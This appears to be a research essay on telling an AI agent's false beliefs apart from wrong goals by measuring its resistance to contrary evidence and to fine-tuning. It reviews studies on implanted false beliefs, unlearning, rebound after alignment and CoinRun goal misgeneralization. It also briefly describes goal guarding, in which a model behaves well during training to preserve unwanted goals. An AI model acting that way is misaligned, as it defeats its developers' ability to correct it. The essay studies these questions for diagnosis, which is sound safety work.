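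That result also shows why resistance to evidence doesn't prove that a model has a goal. Training on documents about baking gives a model no obvious reason to want cakes to bake at 450°F. A model can defend such a claim through a four-turn debate because it believes the claim, then give it up when search results contradict it. People behave in much the same way when they hold a false belief that they think they have good reason to hold.

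Evidence of a goal has to come from a gap between belief and action. Agent B showed such a gap in the earlier coin example, when a clue made it more confident that the coin was on the left but it kept moving to the right. This gap could also mean that B's updated belief did not affect its choice of action, or that B acts from habit.

A further test is to change which action would serve the suspected goal. If a barrier blocks the direct path to the right-hand end but a detour starts on the left, an agent that has the goal of reaching that end and understands the layout should go left. An agent with only a habit of moving right will walk into the barrier. Evidence about the coin does not change the agent's goal, but evidence about how to achieve that goal should still change its behaviour.

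## Resistance to fine-tuning: how it is measured and what causes it

To measure resistance to fine-tuning, researchers pick a target, train the model towards it and count the steps, tokens or examples needed to reach it. The target may be a loss on some kind of text, a test score or how often a behaviour occurs. The choice of unit matters because the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of data. Fifty steps use about 2 million tokens at 40,960 tokens per step, but only about 100,000 at 2,048 per step.

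The learning rate also affects measured resistance. If a weight has to move by 1 and its gradient stays at 0.01, gradient descent takes 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps at 0.1. If the rate is too high, the weight can overshoot its target and never reach it. In *DETER*, a study of medical knowledge, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore tried several rates on each model and reported the fastest. The next lower and next higher rates always took longer or failed.

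The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how robust a model's safe behaviour remains. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from a set of 15,000, then measured how well the models' safe behaviour held up under random changes to the weights. The models kept 62% and 72% of their original robustness when trained on the examples with the largest gradients, and 83% and 88% when trained on examples with medium-sized gradients.

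Chance also affects the results. In the most variable case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two methods for making models resist fine-tuning, and the one that did better with the first seed did worse with the other two.

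Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining curricula received the same fine-tuning on good examples. All of them behaved well when they wrote freely, but direct probing showed that one group still gave unwanted completions a higher probability. Similarly, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which covers five personas, including a sycophantic and an evil one, notes that suppressing the content a persona produces can fall short of removing the persona. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Few Steps Further* that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one.

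### Knowledge that pretraining left out

A model may change slowly because it lacks the internal features that the new behaviour requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about one scientific subject from some of the models' training data. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects but much worse on the removed subject.

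The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that train a finished model to suppress what it knows had generally not lasted more than a few dozen steps. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' earlier training data, and the researchers used a single learning rate.

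The same models could easily use the missing information when it was in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a specific scientific paper. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Answering from memory requires the facts to be stored in the weights, but finding an answer in a passage takes general reading skills, which the filtered models had learned from the rest of their pretraining data.

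Samyak Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, so a little more training can revive capabilities that seemed to be gone. Filtering leaves the model with much less capability for such training to revive.

Glarou and Jaggi went further and trained models against one subject, medicine, during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which changes the weights to raise the loss on them. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model.

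The table compares four treatments of models with about one billion parameters. Token filtering hides individual medical words and whole medical documents. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on a given subject. Here the researchers applied it to the filtered model.

| Treatment | Extra loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
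|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the training needed by about 20. The model treated with RMU was initially slightly worse at medical questions than the suppressed model, yet it needed only a fourteenth as much training. How badly a model does on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much training it will need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found RMU easy to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU needed a thirteenth as many tokens of medical text to catch up as one trained without the medical tokens.

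These figures seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues. Filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in their study, but only 0.10 million, or two to three steps, in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies used different subjects, models and training settings, but the choice of target probably matters too. When Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 521 million parameters reached the PubMed target, its extra loss on medical questions was 1.54, no better than the 1.37 it had before fine-tuning. It may have learned how medical papers are written without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, which are harder to answer from style alone.

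Even the suppressed model caught up after training on 0.010% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also don't know why suppression works. The suppressed models may contain less medical knowledge, or they may store it in a form that is slower to recover. Missing features are a plausible explanation of the resistance, but the experiments haven't established it.

### Elasticity and the volume of earlier data

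Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models also resist fine-tuning because there is far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and fitting the largest datasets best saves the most bits overall.

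Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model that has compressed a large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a small one, such as examples of good behaviour. The model is then trained on a third, still smaller dataset, which worsens its compression of the first two by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes. If there was 1,000 times as much pretraining text as there were examples of good behaviour, compression of the examples worsens about 1,000 times as much as compression of the text. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where a spring 1,000 times stiffer than the other stretches a thousandth as far. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

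In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained the first copy on answers written by the second (forward), and the second copy on answers written by the first (inverse). If models tend to return to their pretrained state, the inverse direction should be easier. Training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets.

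However, the differences ranged from large (0.159 against 0.202) to tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copy's answers may have been easier to predict. If so, the lower loss would not show that anything was pulling the model back.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for a rebound by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes a particular distribution of data and that they could not test elasticity across all of training.

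The theorem also treats all the data as one pool, so it doesn't account for order. Order did matter when Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining. After further training as assistants, models trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on only about a tenth as many, all at the very end of pretraining.

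Tice and colleagues also tested elasticity directly by fine-tuning their finished assistants on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and found no return to pretrained behaviour. The model trained on extra accounts of badly behaved AI was more misaligned than the ordinary model before assistant training but less misaligned afterwards, which is hard to explain by data volume alone. They suggest that plentiful examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Pretraining on good examples did not protect models against later training on bad ones, since narrow training on harmful advice made all four of their main models broadly misaligned.

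### A pull from the model's own predictions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account of the rebound that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. A supervised training step lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts to make room for the training example. A model that nearly always gives the same good answer therefore has the most to lose from training on something else. In a simplified case, the pull on good behaviour is

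−p × C₊ + (1 − p) × C₋,

where p is the probability of a good answer. C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the good and bad answers are: each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens within that group.

Suppose p is 0.9 and C₋ is 0.1. If every good answer starts with the same word, C₊ is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If the good answers are spread evenly over ten opening words, C₊ is 0.1 and the pull is only −0.08. The model behaves well 90% of the time in both cases, but its good behaviour is much less stable in the first case.

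Huang and colleagues tested this by training models to give safe answers, using either a fixed template or more varied wording. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on ordinary instructions. The models trained on the template lost their safe behaviour faster, although both groups started at the same level. They couldn't measure the pull itself in models of this size, so the experiment tests only a prediction of the theory.

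The account also applies to bad behaviour. After narrow training made models broadly misaligned, a few training steps on harmless data removed most of the misalignment. This fits the elasticity account too, since the models were returning to their original behaviour.

Another experiment, by Huang and colleagues, distinguishes better between the two accounts. They trained a model towards a behaviour, trained it back until its score matched the original model's, and then trained it towards the behaviour again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this, because the models began relearning with about the same scores. Two models that behave alike can therefore differ in their resistance because of their earlier training.

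### Trained values and implanted beliefs

Some trained values are easy to overturn. In shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues, a few examples that favoured profit overturned a model's trained behaviour but not its stated preference for rules. A test of its stated values would therefore have found much more resistance than a test of its choices.

An implanted belief may survive an argument, but that doesn't show how much further training it would survive. O'Brien and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They added false documents about the filtered subject to the last stage of pretraining, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the truth harder to learn. The models seemed slightly slower to learn it, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the models' scores on the subject, perhaps because the models became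 familiar enough with it to guess well.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents didn't implant a coherent set of beliefs, because they had rewritten each one separately. This would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistency between documents matters more than realism. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a firmly implanted belief would resist fine-tuning.

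### Weak gradients and behaviour that never occurs

Training can also fail to change a behaviour because it produces almost no gradient. Suppose a model does something wrong with probability p = sigmoid(z), and reinforcement learning subtracts 1 from its reward each time. The expected penalty is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at p = 0.005 it is about 0.005, or 50 times smaller. Examples of the right behaviour also give a weak signal, because a model that already behaves well in nearly every training situation has little to learn from them.

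In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), Gemma-2-27B cooperated in over 95% of the rounds of a game before training. In one training run, a moral reward for its actions applied in fewer than 0.5% of episodes. The gradient from this reward was close to zero, and the training curves stayed flat. There was hardly anything for the reward to correct, but an observer who saw only those curves might have concluded that the model was resisting.

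If the wrong behaviour never occurs in training, reinforcement learning can't penalise it. Millions more steps on the original CoinRun levels, for example, would have given the agent no reason to go for the coin when it wasn't at the end of the level. A language model that misbehaves only when a question contains certain formatting marks could likewise keep that habit through long training on unmarked questions. Adding even a few cases in which the behaviour occurs and is penalised could make a large difference, so the amount of unsuccessful training is by itself a poor measure of resistance.

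A model might also resist change by behaving well during training to preserve its existing goals. Tice and colleagues call this goal guarding.

A model with no goal to protect can still change slowly under training because of missing features, earlier data, weak gradients or gaps in the training data, so slow change is not by itself evidence of a goal. An unwanted goal also doesn't have to change slowly. In the earlier coin example, one gradient step corrected agent B, which had an odd goal, about as much as agent A, which had a false belief.

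## What the two kinds of resistance show together

A behaviour can resist evidence, fine-tuning, both, or neither. Experiments offer reasonably clear examples of three of these four combinations.

New evidence in the input and changes to the weights can each usually correct an ordinary factual error, such as an outdated answer. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, with five questions about each. In one item, Andres Patel had run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and the models had to say who was now the fastest man over that distance. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly answered such questions correctly when the item was in their context. Fine-tuning on the item alone worked poorly, but fine-tuning on questions and answers the model had written about the news worked much better. With that method, the larger models scored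 nearly as well on the mathematics and coding items as they did with the news in context.

A model can keep a true belief when a prompt contradicts it, yet lose that belief through training. Llama 3.3 70B still believed that Kansas voters had rejected an abortion amendment when given a false system prompt, but training on synthetic documents replaced that belief. For most of their false claims, Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, before the model began to favor the claim.

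O'Brien and colleagues trained models without text on one scientific subject. These models show the reverse, since they could use a passage about the subject in their context but resisted long fine-tuning on the subject.

| | Yields to fine-tuning | Resists fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to evidence | An outdated answer about a sprint record | Questions on a subject missing from pretraining |
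| Resists evidence | A true belief that survives a false system prompt | No clean case |

The Kansas belief is in its cell of the table only because the prompt contained assertions. Detailed search results supporting a false claim often changed the original model's beliefs, so the Kansas belief might move up a row if the prompt contained better evidence.

Nobody seems to have measured a clear case of resistance to both context and fine-tuning. The belief that gravity follows an inverse square law comes close. After 40,000 documents against it, the model could still defend it in some tests, but used the false law in others. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with an added safeguard resisted context and fine-tuning separately, but not the two combined. Since more training may always succeed where less failed, any claim of resistance to both would hold only up to a stated amount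 of training.

### Why neither resistance predicts the other

The outdated sprint record yields to a few sentences in a prompt and yields readily to fine-tuning. The missing subject also yields to evidence, but not readily to fine-tuning, while the Kansas belief yields to fine-tuning but not to a few sentences in a prompt. An observer therefore could not work out one kind of resistance by measuring the other.

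Three hand-picked cases can't show how often the two come apart, however. They also involve different models and different tasks.

Park and colleagues' comparison is fairer, because they asked the same models the same questions with the news in the input and after fine-tuning on it. Even so, the same fact could count as easy or hard to train, depending on how they laid out the data. When they placed the news item in front of each training question, the models learned almost nothing, because the news made the answers easy to predict and so left little error for training to correct.

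### Earlier training as a common cause

A critic could accept these cases as exceptions and still expect the two kinds of resistance to rise together, because both grow with the amount of earlier training. A fact that appeared ten thousand times in a model's training data should be hard to change, whether through new evidence in the inputs or through changes to the weights.

Two papers offer some support for this. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compared how much context changed a model's answers about real things and invented ones, such as the official language of a real or a fictional country. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, context changed the answers about real things significantly less for 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 closed ones. A model with 70 million parameters showed no such difference, perhaps because it had learned too little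 about the real things. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that language models can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new data after long training. Making the models larger delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

The objection fits less well with Ji and colleagues' finding that the rebound was stronger in models with more pretraining. More early training can therefore make a later behaviour easier to remove.

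The amount of training is also a poor guide to which facts resist evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was less persuasive about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this property predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity, a rough proxy for how often it came up in training. Resistance to fine-tuning also has causes unrelated to how much evidence supports a particular belief. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), how well models learned six reasoning tasks depended on weight decay, a pretraining setting that pulls weights towards zero.

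The two kinds of resistance can differ even in a very simple learner, such as one that predicts coin tosses. Of the two earlier predictions of 0.5, one was based on one head in two tosses and the other on twenty heads in forty. By Laplace's rule of succession, the first reaches 0.75 after 4 more heads in a row and the second after 42. If each prediction is instead stored as a single weight and trained on heads with a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so both pass 0.75 on the seventh step. The weight holds the prediction but not the number of tosses behind it, and the trainer chose the learning rate without regard to that number. If the rate had shrunk in proportion to the earlier evidence, the two resistances would have matched.

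The two kinds of resistance may well correlate across ordinary facts. But a loose correlation doesn't make either measurement redundant, and the behaviours that don't fit it are the ones that most need a diagnosis.

### Two models trained to the same prediction

The experiment that Li and colleagues left to future work would test part of this directly. It would take two models that make the same prediction, one trained on examples that resemble evidence and the other trained directly on the target probability. It would then give both the same contrary evidence and compare how fast their predictions change and what curve the changes follow.

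Suppose both models predict heads with probability 0.7. That is the right prediction after 6 heads in 8 tosses, and also after 48 heads in 68. Sixteen new tosses with only 4 heads should lower it to 11/26, or 0.42, if it is based on 8 tosses, but only to 53/86, or 0.62, if it is based on 68. If the model trained on evidence responds as it should after 68 tosses and the other doesn't, fine-tuning can store the strength of a belief as well as its content. If they respond alike, the training history changed only the prediction.

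The shape of the curve also matters. One model might revise its answer a little after every toss, while the other keeps its answer for ten tosses and then abandons it.

If the evidence consisted of separate tosses, each with the same prompt, the two kinds of training would be almost identical. For a model that assigns probability q to heads, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is q − 1 after a head and q after a tail. When 70% of the tosses are heads, the average is q − 0.7, which is also the gradient for training on the target 0.7. The experiment would therefore need examples that contain something more, such as records of different lengths.

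Matching the models is also harder than it sounds. In Li and colleagues' context experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss followed a record of 64 tosses fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) but hardly responded to a stated probability (a slope of 0.01). When the model was asked a question about the coin, its answer followed the stated probability but hardly responded to the record. Two fine-tuned models could likewise agree on one of these measures and differ on the other, so an experimenter should match them on both.

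It would also be useful to train fresh copies of both models towards a new prediction and count the steps each needs. If the models responded differently to evidence but needed the same number of steps, this would show that one kind of resistance can differ without the other when nearly everything else is held constant.

### What each combination supports

When new information in the input corrects a network's failure, that suggests the cause was a false belief rather than a wrong goal. How strongly it suggests this depends on how often the same information would correct a failure caused by a wrong goal. Suppose, for illustration, that it corrects 80% of failures caused by false beliefs and 20% of those caused by wrong goals. An observer who initially considers the two causes equally likely should, after seeing a correction, be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, confident that the cause was a false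 belief. If fine-tuning corrects 90% of both kinds of failure, a correction by fine-tuning should leave the observer's confidence in either cause at 50%.

Evidence in the context can correct a model's behaviour without correcting a false belief. The text may cue another role, as when a model with a harmful persona is shown answers from an ordinary AI. It may also give a model with a bad goal a reason to behave well, just as an employee who pads his expenses will stop when he hears of an audit, although he was never mistaken about what he had spent. An experimenter can guard against the first problem by comparing the evidence with text in the same format and tone that has no bearing on the claim, and against the second by leaving out anything about monitoring or consequences.

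When a behaviour changes in response to evidence in the network's inputs but resists training, a false or missing belief is still the better explanation. Resistance to training doesn't count against this explanation. It suggests that the fault is hard to repair in the weights, perhaps because the network lacks the necessary features or the training signal is weak.

Behaviour that resists evidence but yields to training has the most possible explanations. The agent may have a wrong goal, but every other cause of resistance to evidence is still possible. The agent may even be right, as Llama was about the Kansas vote. Resistance to both evidence and training would fit a goal that the agent protects during training, but it would fit a well-supported belief equally well if the network had become slow to learn anything.

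### A diagnostic procedure

An investigator can get more from the two measurements by taking them in a particular order.

1. Save the original weights and run each test on a fresh copy. Repeat the training runs, since the same data can give different results by chance.

2. Test evidence before training. Fine-tuning overwrites the state under diagnosis and can also change how a model uses its context. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, as models learned the news through training, they became worse at answering questions with the same news in view, though longer training often restored the ability.

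3. Vary the strength, source and form of the evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In one, which simply swapped a name in a passage, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages in support of the wrong answer, they followed the context 96% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible. Even layout can matter. Llama-3.1-8B all but ignored sixteen new coin tosses when Li and colleagues added them to the end of the old record instead of starting a new line.

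4. Check that the network registered the evidence. If it didn't, the earlier tests measured perception and reveal little about belief or goals.

5. Measure training cost against a control behaviour in the same model, with a similar starting frequency, data format and training settings. If the suspect behaviour takes 400 steps to change and the control takes 100, the ratio is 4. In a network that learns half as fast, the figures might be 800 and 200, but the ratio would be the same. The settings have to match because they can dominate the result. When Slocum and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to the smallest possible LoRA additions, one pass through their documents worked much worse than usual, but ten passes implanted the false beliefs strongly.

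6. Test the trained copy in new situations chosen so that a change of belief and a change of goal predict different actions. In the earlier two-agent example, putting the coin plainly on the right would help to distinguish an agent that had only corrected its belief from one that had learned to dislike the right-hand end.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates a related kind of testing. The system proposes a cause for an agent's failure, then runs the agent on tasks that test whether the same error recurs. It produced 536 descriptions of failure modes from 1,244 failures across 22 agent configurations, and human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions it assigned. Such tests help distinguish a recurring error from a task that was too hard. To distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal, they would also have to vary what the agent knows and which action would serve the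 suspected goal.

### The agent that runs past the coin

The CoinRun agent has no memory, so it can use only the evidence in the current frame. An experimenter could strengthen that evidence by placing the coin directly beside the agent or showing several coins at once. If the agent still ran past, the experimenter would next check whether it had detected any coin.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This result doesn't show whether the critic fails to detect the coin or detects it and gives it no value. A probe that could read the coin's position from the activations would rule out the first explanation. The part of the network that chooses moves would need a separate test, because what it had learned differed from what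 the critic had learned.

In another of their experiments, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent would have had some reason to stop there if it wanted to reach the wall, or if it wanted the coin and believed the coin was beside the wall. A simple tendency to move right explains the result better than either of these goals.

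Their game with keys and chests is a harder case. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce collected more keys than they needed where keys were plentiful. They might have valued keys for their own sake, or wrongly expected to find more chests. But sometimes an agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen that displayed pictures of the keys it already held. That looks more like valuing keys, unless the agent mistook the pictures for keys in the maze.

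Armstrong and colleagues got a CoinRun agent to collect more coins with further training, but they didn't train a control behaviour for comparison, so we can't tell whether running right was unusually hard to change with training. The higher score also doesn't show what changed in the agent. One could test the retrained agent on levels with the coin to the left of the start, with the coin in open space far from any wall, and with no coin at all. If it collected only coins that lay on its way to the right, training would have added a detour to its tendency to run right. If it also turned back for coins on the left, its goal would probably have changed.

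The evidence so far suggests that the network has a tendency to move right rather than a false belief about the coin, but nobody has shown that the part of the network that chooses the moves registers a displaced coin.

### If fine-tuning fixes the behaviour anyway

A developer might see no need to know whether a belief or a goal caused the behaviour if fine-tuning corrects it in either case.

Sometimes that is right. A machine that sorts parcels on one conveyor belt may never encounter a situation that its training and tests didn't cover, so if it now sorts correctly, the cause of its old mistake hardly matters.

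The cause matters when the system will face new situations, because a correction can succeed on the training examples and fail elsewhere. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) studied models that had learned new facts by fine-tuning. For example, a model could state which country a city was in but then fail to name that country's capital. Moving the model's internal representation of the fact to a different place in the network improved performance at once, even where further fine-tuning had stopped helping. The model had stored the fact, but its reasoning didn't reliably use it.

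A diagnosis can also help the developer choose an easier repair. If the agent lacks a fact, supplying it in the context may be enough, and the developer can later withdraw or correct it without changing the weights. If the agent has the wrong goal, better information may only help it pursue that goal more effectively. The developer then needs training examples in which the wrong goal and the intended one require different actions.
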